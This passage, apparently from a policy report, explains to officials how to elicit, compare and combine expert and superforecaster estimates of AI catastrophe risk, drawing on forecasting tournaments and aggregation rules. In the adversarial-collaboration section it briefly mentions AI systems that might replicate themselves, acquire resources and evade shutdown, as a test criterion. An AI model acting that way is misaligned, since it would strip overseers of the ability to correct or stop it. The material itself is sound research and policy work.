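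Rank can undo the benefits of discussion. If a general opens the meeting by saying that the grid is secure, lower-ranking members who disagree may keep quiet, and a panel of eight may hear only the general's opinion. To reduce this risk, the facilitator can collect the first estimates in writing, show them without names and invite the most junior members to speak first. The second estimates should be private too. These precautions take little effort, but researchers have yet to test them on panels of officials judging AI risk.

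Some workshop participants thought AI developers should produce the first version of a risk model and outside evaluators should then challenge it. They also agreed that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Officials have conflicts of interest too, since a department that has promised an industry quick approvals may want a low estimate.

A staged model makes such a number easy to produce. Suppose the rule allows a release if the risk is below 1 in 10,000. An official who wants to approve the AI model in the example can get below that threshold by lowering each stage by a third, to about 13%, 3%, 17% and 13%. No single answer would look unreasonable. The panel should therefore record its estimates before its members learn what total would permit the release.

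## What forecasting tournaments show about whose estimates to trust

Instead of working out her own probability of catastrophe, an official can use an estimate from people who have studied the question for longer. Her department would also find it harder to adjust someone else's estimate to fall below the level that permits a release. But these estimates differ. In 2022, AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and superforecasters gave 2.13%. She could try to choose between the two groups by checking which has forecast better so far.

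### How researchers identified superforecasters

Between 2011 and 2015, participants in the Good Judgment Project gave probabilities for questions such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost or whether a country would see protests. Philip Tetlock's team scored the answers and gave the name "superforecasters" to the people who were most accurate over a year or two. Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 study, told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters have stayed accurate on later questions of the same kind, so luck is a poor explanation for their record.

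That record covers a narrow range of questions. According to Karger, most evidence about forecasting skill comes from events with a true probability between 20% and 80%, and most of it concerns the next two years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, cites a six-year comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. It also cites a study of 25-year political forecasts, in which experts beat simple base rates on some types of question but were much less accurate than on forecasts of two years or less. An AI catastrophe by 2100 is rarer and further away than almost anything in a superforecaster's record.

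### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or long-run risks in general. The organisers spent about six months defining the events so that any disagreements between participants would be about the same thing.

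The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant gave forecasts without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and then revised them.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other before revising again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

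Participants won cash prizes if their teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes for accuracy, so for distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will say. The hope is that thinking a question through carefully is the best way to guess what other careful people will conclude. However, participants who correctly predict the others' answers earn the same reward even if those answers are wrong.

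The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The two AI rows come from Rosenberg and colleagues and the others from Karger's interview.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
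| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| A natural event, such as an asteroid strike, causes human extinction | 0.004% | almost the same | 1 |

The last row shows that the experts didn't give higher estimates for every danger. Asteroid impacts have left a record going back millions of years, so both groups could start from the same base rate. Their estimates diverged on dangers that have no such record.

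The experts and superforecasters also agreed about AI more than the ratios suggest. The experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected one in 2060. For an AI that had written three New York Times bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance. Much of the dispute was therefore about what capable AI would do to the world and how well governments and companies would respond, and knowing how to build AI is less of an advantage on those questions.

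Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill until the two groups converged on good predictions. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not near ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

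The first of those findings also has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The overestimates of colleagues' opinions are harder to excuse, because the organisers could check them against what those colleagues had said. Still, someone who misjudges her colleagues' opinions can be right about AI.

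### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than the other group. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI systems later achieved.

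| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The gold medal result favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or almost 4 to 1. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four happened largely because AI models improved faster than most people expected. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

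The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts had also expected faster change than the superforecasters in AI, where their forecasts were closer. Perhaps specialists tend to expect their own field to move quickly, in which case the AI experts' forecasts were better partly because AI did move quickly.

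Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the level of the third-worst participant in a hundred.

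The gap between the public and the tournament's participants is the best argument for officials borrowing an estimate. The tournament had no group of officials, but most officials are probably closer to the educated public than to either group of participants. Some of the gap may reflect effort, since the participants had months, teammates and prizes. An official with a good briefing and a free week might do better than the public did, though nobody has tested this.

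Individual participants of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would have a perfect record until a catastrophe happened, but it would be useless to an official worried about one because it would give a probability of zero every year.

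The Institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so an official can't find the right number by copying the most accurate forecasters in the tournament.

That doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. A score on a few dozen questions is a noisy measure of skill, which weakens any correlation. The participants were also too similar in accuracy for a strong pattern to show. Karger had expected a muddled result, because people who disagreed sharply about risk had made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. If two groups make the same forecasts for 2025, the outcomes can't show which group is right about 2100.

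The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

### What would change each side's mind

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. It aimed to find questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

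The participants had eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view, and a final survey suggested that both sides understood the opposing arguments well. Even so, the sceptics' median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited governments' and the public's response to the newly released GPT-4. The two groups' final ranges didn't overlap, since the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

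Participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might change people's minds, nearly all with outcomes that would be known by 2030. For the most promising, each participant estimated how likely the event was and what her probability of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what her probability would have to be if it didn't. The table gives separate medians for each figure for six of the events, so the numbers in a row aren't as consistent with each other as one person's would be.

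| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator concludes that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
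| The 2022 tournament's median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

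Apart from one question that runs to 2070, the most informative event for each side was a change of mind among people like themselves. The concerned group would learn most from alignment researchers changing their minds, which wouldn't move the median sceptic at all, and the sceptics would learn most from superforecasters changing theirs. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably seen new evidence. But an official who adopts either side's estimate is also partly adopting that community's current opinion.

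The first event in the table was expected to reduce disagreement the most. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical pair, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.2% and a concerned participant whose estimate is 22.9%. If an evaluator finds the dangerous abilities, the sceptic's estimate barely changes and the concerned participant's rises to 30.5%, widening the gap from about 23 percentage points to 30. If no evaluator finds them by the end of 2030, the concerned participant's estimate falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to 19 points. The second outcome is more likely, so on average the gap shrinks by about one point. The best question that 22 people could find in two months was expected to remove only about 5% of their disagreement.

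Small probabilities limit how much anyone can expect to learn. The median sceptic would raise her estimate from about 0.1% to 1% if an evaluator found the dangerous abilities, but to be consistent she can give that finding at most a 10% chance.

The concerned group's estimate would be 9% instead of 22% after a pause, but that difference includes more than the effect of pausing. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took into account everything they could infer about the world from the event. Countries that could agree on a pause and enforce it would probably be handling AI more carefully in other ways too. An official considering a delay needs to know what the delay itself would change, so she has to ask for that explicitly. Participants also made the pause and testing estimates quickly, spending about ten minutes on each.

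The Forecasting Research Institute expects most of the questions to resolve in 2030, although some could resolve "yes" earlier. The break-ins that AI developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 bear on the first question but don't settle it. That question resolves "yes" only if METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project concludes that leading models can do all three things in the wild. The accord between AI companies and the US president is voluntary, so it doesn't settle the testing question either.

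The deepest disagreements were about matters that no event by 2030 would test. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which drove many less intelligent species to extinction. They were comparing AI with different classes of past cases, and a few years of test results won't show which class is the right one.

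### Why a track record can't settle the matter

Suppose an official is comparing two forecasters on a long list of questions about rare disasters whose outcomes are now known. One gave every disaster a probability of 0.1%, and the other gave 1%. If the first is right, how many questions will it take for the record to favour him by 20 to 1?

Each disaster that doesn't happen favours him by 0.999 to 0.99, which adds 0.00905 to the logarithm of the odds in his favour. Each disaster that does happen favours his rival by ten to one and subtracts 2.303. Since disasters happen once in a thousand questions, the average gain per question is

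0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.00674

The official needs a total of ln 20, or 2.996. Dividing 2.996 by 0.00674 gives about 445 questions.

Even 445 questions may not be enough, because that figure is an average. If no disaster happens, the odds in favour of the right forecaster reach 20 to 1 after about 331 questions. If exactly one happens among the 445, which has a better than one-in-four chance, those odds are less than 6 to 1. Smaller probabilities take many more questions, about 4,500 to tell 0.01% from 0.1%.

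The tournament's medians for AI catastrophe, 2.13% and 12%, are easier to tell apart. If 2.13% is right, the outcomes of about 45 independent questions would favour it over 12% by 20 to 1. But the official has only one question about AI catastrophe, and it doesn't resolve until 2100.

The questions also have to be independent, but disasters often share causes. By a common rule of thumb, n questions with an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 445 questions are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. The four AI results in the 2025 scoring are a small example of shared causes, since one surprise accounted for most of them.

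The way organisers score forecasts can distort the record as well. A question such as "Will an AI incident kill at least 50 people within ten years?" can resolve as "yes" at any time, but it can resolve as "no" only at the end. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this gives impatient forecasters a reason to exaggerate. They care more about a score they will receive soon, and only a "yes" can bring one soon. If organisers use the Brier score, the best report for such a forecaster is

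(p + qr) / (1 + qr)

where p is her true probability, q is the probability that the event happens early and r is the extra weight she gives to an early score. Suppose she believes the incident is 10% likely, with half of that in the first five years, and cares twice as much about scores from those years. Then p is 0.10, q is 0.05 and r is 1, so she should report 14.3%.

Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of this behaviour in data from the forecasting website Metaculus. Published forecasts of wars, breakthroughs and disasters probably overstate how likely these events are to happen soon.

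Before Karger and Tetlock's own tournament began, they and Atanasov wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### Whose estimate to borrow

The 2025 scoring gives some support to the view that AI is changing too fast for anyone but the experts to follow, which might still lead an official to prefer their estimates. But the support is only for forecasts of test results, such as a gold medal in mathematics. Whether such progress leads to the death of 10% of humanity depends on much that AI experts don't study.

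The experts in the tournament may also have been unusually worried, because people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. When the Institute put a similar question to a different group of experts in 2026, the median was 5% instead of 12%. Four years had passed, so recruitment may not explain the whole difference, but an official who hears that "experts say 12%" should ask how those experts were recruited.

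Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that selection could have worked in the other direction, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. He was not very concerned about this, because the experts' answers resembled those in earlier surveys.

The superforecasters' advantages are their forecasting record and a smaller professional stake in the answer. Whether governments would stop a dangerous AI system in time is also closer to the political questions they are known for forecasting well. But on average they gave less than a 10% chance to the AI progress that then occurred, and someone who expects AI to improve slowly will naturally expect less danger from it by any given date. Selection affected the superforecasters too, as three told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong. Those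 who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general, so even their 2.13% estimate could be higher than a full sample would give.

Both groups could be wrong, and Karger warned against assuming that the truth lies somewhere between them. Very little research has tested whether anyone can tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion. Asking for odds instead of percentages might also change both groups' answers, as it changed the public's. If so, a compromise between their estimates would also depend on which format was used.

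On balance, the evidence gives an official a modest reason to trust experts more on how quickly AI will improve, and no good reason to prefer either group on how likely it is to kill people. She should get both estimates and, as Karger suggests, check whether her decision depends on which one she uses. If she would act on any chance of catastrophe above 1%, then 2.13% and 12% lead to the same decision. If her threshold is 5%, her decision depends on which group she trusts, and she should tell her minister so. Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration would not have objected to the 1% threshold. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

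An official can't use either figure to decide whether to release a particular model next month, because both cover all AI systems until 2100. But in the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if an evaluator found that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. She can test the model for those abilities without first deciding whose probability is right.

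## Combining many estimates into one

Five officials estimate the probability that a new AI model will cause an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Their minister wants a single number, but the usual rules for combining estimates (aggregation) give results from 0.02% to 5.3%. The choice of rule can therefore affect the result far more than one official changing her mind.

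### Why averaging helps

Each official makes some errors of her own, perhaps because she misread a sentence in the briefing or just finished a frightening article. These errors partly cancel when the organiser averages the estimates. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) note in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that averaging still helps when people's errors are correlated, but it helps less.

The rule of thumb for correlated disaster questions applies to people too. If each official's error in log-odds has a typical size of σ, and any two officials' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the average of n estimates is

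σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If σ = 2, each official's odds are typically wrong by a factor of about 7. Averaging five officials' estimates reduces that factor to 2.4 if their errors are independent, but only to 4.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, averaging a thousand estimates would still leave a factor of 4.1.

Officials who read the same briefing and answer the same question probably share many errors. The 912 graduates' estimates of extinction risk fell sharply when the response format changed, which shows how large a shared error can be even in a big sample. Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, recalls an old joke about asking 1,000 people the size of the emperor's nose. The average of their answers may look very precise even if none of them knows anything about the emperor.

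Keeping officials apart would make their errors more independent, but it would also stop them from sharing what they know. In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters who could see the spread of others' forecasts were more accurate than those who worked alone, and that teams who discussed their reasons were more accurate still. Discussion therefore seems worthwhile, but afterwards the officials' estimates rest on much of the same evidence, which affects the choice of rule for combining them.

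### Five rules applied to one panel

The arithmetic mean, (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n, is 5.3% for this panel. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends using it when one expert is right, the others' estimates add no information, and nobody can tell which expert to believe. The minister should then give each of the five estimates a one-in-five chance of being correct, which makes the overall probability of catastrophe their mean.

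The highest estimate dominates the mean. Here the official who said 20% contributes three-quarters of the total. A commenter on the essay imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets seem well worth buying. Another commenter replies that the tenth person sometimes knows something the others don't. The minister can't tell from the numbers alone whether the official who said 20% has such knowledge or is mistaken.

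The median is the middle estimate, in this case 1%. It suits a panel whose members are as likely to guess too high as too low. It also limits the effect of an extreme answer, since the official who said 20% could have said 90% without changing it. But the median would also stay at 1% if her estimate was high because she had found a serious flaw in the model's safeguards.

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the officials' odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the nth root. This is the same as averaging their log-odds:

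pooled log-odds = (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n

The five log-odds are −6.91, −5.29, −4.60, −2.94 and −1.39. Their average is −4.23, which corresponds to a probability of 1.4%. Averaging log-odds makes sense if all the officials are estimating the same risk and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

Averaging the log-odds is sensitive to very small estimates. If the official who said 0.1% had said 1 in a million, the pooled figure would fall from 1.4% to 0.37%, while the mean would hardly change. An answer of 0% would make the pooled figure zero, whatever the others said. The pooled probabilities may also not add up to 100%. In the essay's example, three experts divide 100% among three outcomes, each giving 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. The pooled figure for each outcome is 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

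Performance weighting gives more influence to people who have been more accurate. The weighted mean of the estimates is w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1, and the same weights can be used to average log-odds. This assumes that accuracy on past questions carries over to this one. Giving the official at 20% three times the weight of each colleague raises the mean to 9.5%, while giving the triple weight to the official at 0.1% instead lowers it to 3.8%.

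Extremizing multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor *a* greater than 1, which moves the result closer to 0% or 100%. With *a* = 2, the panel's −4.23 becomes −8.45, or about 0.02%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives the main argument for it. A forecaster who knows that she is missing information should keep her estimate closer to 50%. If her colleagues do the same but each is missing something different, the group has more information than any member's cautious estimate reflects. If all members have shrunk their log-odds to a fraction *c* of what the full evidence would justify, multiplying by 1/*c* reverses the shrinkage.

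The table compares this panel with one that answers an ordinary political question.

| Rule | Catastrophe: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% | Ordinary question: 55%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.3% | 66% |
| Mean with triple weight on the highest estimate | 9.5% | 70% |
| Median | 1% | 65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 67% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2 | 0.02% | 80% |

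On the ordinary question, the highest estimate is only about 1.5 times the lowest, so any kind of average will be near 65%. On the catastrophe question, the highest is 200 times the lowest, so the averages can differ much more. Extremizing widens the gap further because doubling the log-odds squares the odds. Odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, but odds of 1 to 68 become 1 to nearly 4,700. The mean for the catastrophe is therefore about 250 times the extremized figure.

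### The starting point for extremizing

Whether to extremize depends on how much the officials' evidence overlaps. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. If they saw the same flip, the pooled estimate should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, someone who knew about both should say 3/4, which is higher than either expert's estimate.

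The right combined estimate also depends on the probability the experts started from. Suppose two experts collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If they both started from 50%, each found evidence against the event, and the combined estimate should be 10%. If they both started from 10%, each found evidence for the event, and the combined estimate should be 50%.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, therefore define extremizing as a move away from the base rate instead of away from 50%. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. In log-odds, with B for the base rate's log-odds, a simple version of the rule is

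pooled log-odds = B + a × (average log-odds − B)

The next table applies this to the five officials, again with a factor of 2.

| Base rate the officials started from | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 2.1% |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 68% |

The usual version of extremizing makes the assumption in the first row. It treats an official who says 20% as having found evidence against a catastrophe, because 20% is below 50%. But anyone who knew nothing about the model would start far below 50%, so her 20% reflects evidence for a catastrophe. The correction based on Friedman's survey of NATO officials failed on rare events for a similar reason. It moved estimates towards the middle of the scale, while ordinary extremizing moves them away from it, but the middle is the wrong reference point for both.

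The 68% in the last row isn't believable either. It would require the officials to have largely separate reasons for worry, but they have probably read the same test results and talked to each other. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that information the experts share weakens the case for extremizing and can even make it right to move the average back towards the base rate. Without an agreed base rate or a measure of how much the officials' evidence overlaps, an organiser has no sound way to choose either B or a, and should leave the pooled estimate unadjusted.

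### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Pooling clearly improves accuracy on questions that have known answers. In the 2025 scoring of the existential risk tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a forecaster from the middle of the field to ahead of about 84% of it. Individual forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The pooled forecasts showed weak signs of improving on that assumption, but they were still no more accurate than extending the current trend.

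The best-known evidence for extremizing comes from the Good Judgment Project's first season. Baron and colleagues took 80 questions with two possible outcomes and grouped the forecasters on each by self-rated expertise. They then found the extremizing factor that gave the best Brier score.

| Self-rated expertise | Pooling rule | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
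| Higher | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremizing the mean reduced its error by 21% for the more expert half and 29% for the less expert half. The less expert half's extremized mean was slightly more accurate, presumably because its members had more varied information to combine. Baron and colleagues chose each extremizing factor after seeing the outcomes, so the gains are probably somewhat larger than a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

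*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) compared extremizing with other adjustments to the forecasts of more than 2,000 people. Extremizing helped most, and taking the median helped nearly as much. Reducing the weight of old forecasts also helped. Weighting people by their scores on tests of intelligence, personality and political knowledge helped least, and people's ratings of their own expertise were marginally useful.

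Past accuracy is a better basis for weights. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. The simple mean of forecasts was less accurate than the prices in a prediction market, where participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. But team forecasts beat the market once the researchers weighted them by past performance, discounted old forecasts and recalibrated the result. Atanasov and colleagues found that small groups of forecasters with excellent records beat groups about three times as large.

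Officials rarely have such records. Scores on Cooke's test questions could determine the weights instead, but a good score on questions about power cuts may be weak evidence of an official's judgement of AI. Without scores of some kind, equal weights are safer than weights based on rank or confidence.

The best factor for extremizing also varies from one group to another. Ungar and colleagues used factors between 3 and 4. In the later Hybrid Forecasting Competition, Benjamin and colleagues got their best results by making the pooled forecasts less extreme at the start of the season and only slightly more extreme by the end. Applying this gentler method to a separate control group's forecasts would have closed about 31% of the gap between that group's best result and their own. Baron and colleagues also mention cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because people's estimates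 were already too extreme. The NATO officials' estimates were too extreme as well, so a panel of officials may need its pooled estimates made less extreme, even on ordinary questions.

None of these studies compares the rules using people's estimates of rare events. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested theirs on loan defaults and faulty used cars, but they used forecasts from statistical models and had ample records of past cases. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under its model of how forecasters share information, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt. That model also measures extremeness from 50%, and the result doesn't cover extremizing a catastrophe estimate by a large factor.

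A factor that minimises the Brier score depends almost entirely on ordinary questions. Moving a forecast from 70% to 84% improves the score by about 0.066 if the event happens, whereas moving one from 1% to 0.01% improves it by only 0.0001 if the event doesn't happen. Tournament data could therefore favour a factor of 2 or 3 while providing almost no information about whether the smallest probabilities were right.

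A safe outcome wouldn't help the minister choose a rule for catastrophes either. It would favour the extremized estimate of 0.02% over the mean of 5.3% by only about 1.06 to 1, while a catastrophe would favour the mean by about 250 to 1.

### When the panel is split

Pooling can produce an estimate that no participant holds. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the median of all 22 final estimates is 2.2%, which lies in the narrow gap between the highest estimate from a sceptic and the lowest from a concerned participant. A minister who saw only that figure might think the participants agreed on a moderate estimate, when they were split into two groups, one above it and one below.

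The result also depends on who is invited, so choosing the panel is a form of weighting, though few organisers would describe it that way. If the organiser of the five-official panel invites two more people who think the risk is 0.1%, the median falls from 1% to 0.5%. If she invites two who think it is 20%, the median rises to 5%. Her choice between these pairs changes the median tenfold without anyone changing an estimate. The mean moves less proportionally, to 3.8% or 9.5%, the same values as when one official at either end received triple weight.

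Random selection would prevent this if there were an obvious population to draw from, but nobody has defined the right mix of security officials, economists and AI specialists for judging a catastrophe. A panel with more AI experts than superforecasters would probably give a higher number than one with more superforecasters, because the two groups' estimates differ so much. The organiser can at least assign seats by department and profession before she knows what anyone thinks. She should also report each group's median separately to show how much the combined estimate depends on the mix.

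Kantor wanted to combine estimates without creating an unjustified appearance of consensus. He asks each expert for a range and a middle value, and his combined graph usually keeps a visible peak for each expert, although two of the six peaks in his example merge because those experts gave the same middle value. For single probabilities, five marks on a logarithmic scale would also show disagreement. The minister would see that four officials gave 5% or less and one gave 20%, and could ask that official why.

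### Choosing the rule before seeing the estimates

Suppose the department allows a release if the pooled risk is below 2%. It would block the model if it used the mean, which is 5.3%, but allow the release if it used the median, the geometric mean of odds or the extremized figure. With a limit of 0.1%, it would allow the release only if it used the extremized figure. Anyone who sees the five estimates before choosing a pooling rule can therefore choose one that gives the decision she prefers and still defend it as a reasonable method.

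The estimated effect of a delay also depends on the rule used to combine the estimates. If every official thinks that waiting until August would cut the risk by a fifth, the combined probability falls by about 1 in 94 using the mean, 1 in 330 using the geometric mean of odds, 1 in 500 using the median and 1 in 12,000 after extremizing. Kantor observes that someone who only wants to compare precautions can tolerate estimates that are all too high by the same factor. The mean and median are suitable for that purpose here because they keep the cut at a fifth, and the geometric mean of odds nearly does. Extremizing by 2 produces a cut of 38%, although every official predicted a fifth.

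Before collecting any estimates, the organiser should write down who will take part, how the estimates will be weighted and pooled, and what she will do with an answer of 0%. If the officials have no record of scored forecasts, the median is a sensible main figure because one careless answer can't move it far. She should report the mean as well, since expected deaths rise in proportion to probability and the most worried official may be the one who is right. For example, the minister might read that the median is 1%, the mean is 5.3% and the five estimates run from 0.1% to 20%. If the minister would decide differently at 1% and 5.3%, she should hear from the official who said 20% before deciding.

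## AI systems as forecasters and assistants

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, and much more accurate than the public. An official who wants a second opinion on her panel's 1% estimate can therefore get one quickly from an AI system. Hiring a team of superforecasters would cost her thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

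### How accurate AI forecasts are

The main comparison between AI and human forecasters comes from ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems give probabilities for future events. Half of its questions come from databases of figures such as share prices and conflict statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, also collected forecasts from the public and from superforecasters in 2024. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that by October 2025, the median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

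In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The overall difference between superforecasters and the best system, from the company Cassi AI, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Cassi's system was also the first to outrank superforecasters on the market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives August market scores of 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100.

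Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected a week later in *Not So Fast*. *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, working largely alone, while the AI systems have kept improving and now answer different questions. It adds that a sports database could settle some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices, which ForecastBench shows participants for each market question. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

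The Institute had conceded in its announcement that the old human baseline grows less reliable with time, and it promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published the results. Dominus examined the copying of the price. Someone who submitted only the price would score 70.9, so both Cassi and the superforecasters seem to have added something to it. But 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

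The Institute's own baseline models, which lack the leading systems' search tools, scored 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it. Most of their apparent skill on these questions came from the people who had set the price. An official asking about a particular AI release will probably have no market price to give the model.

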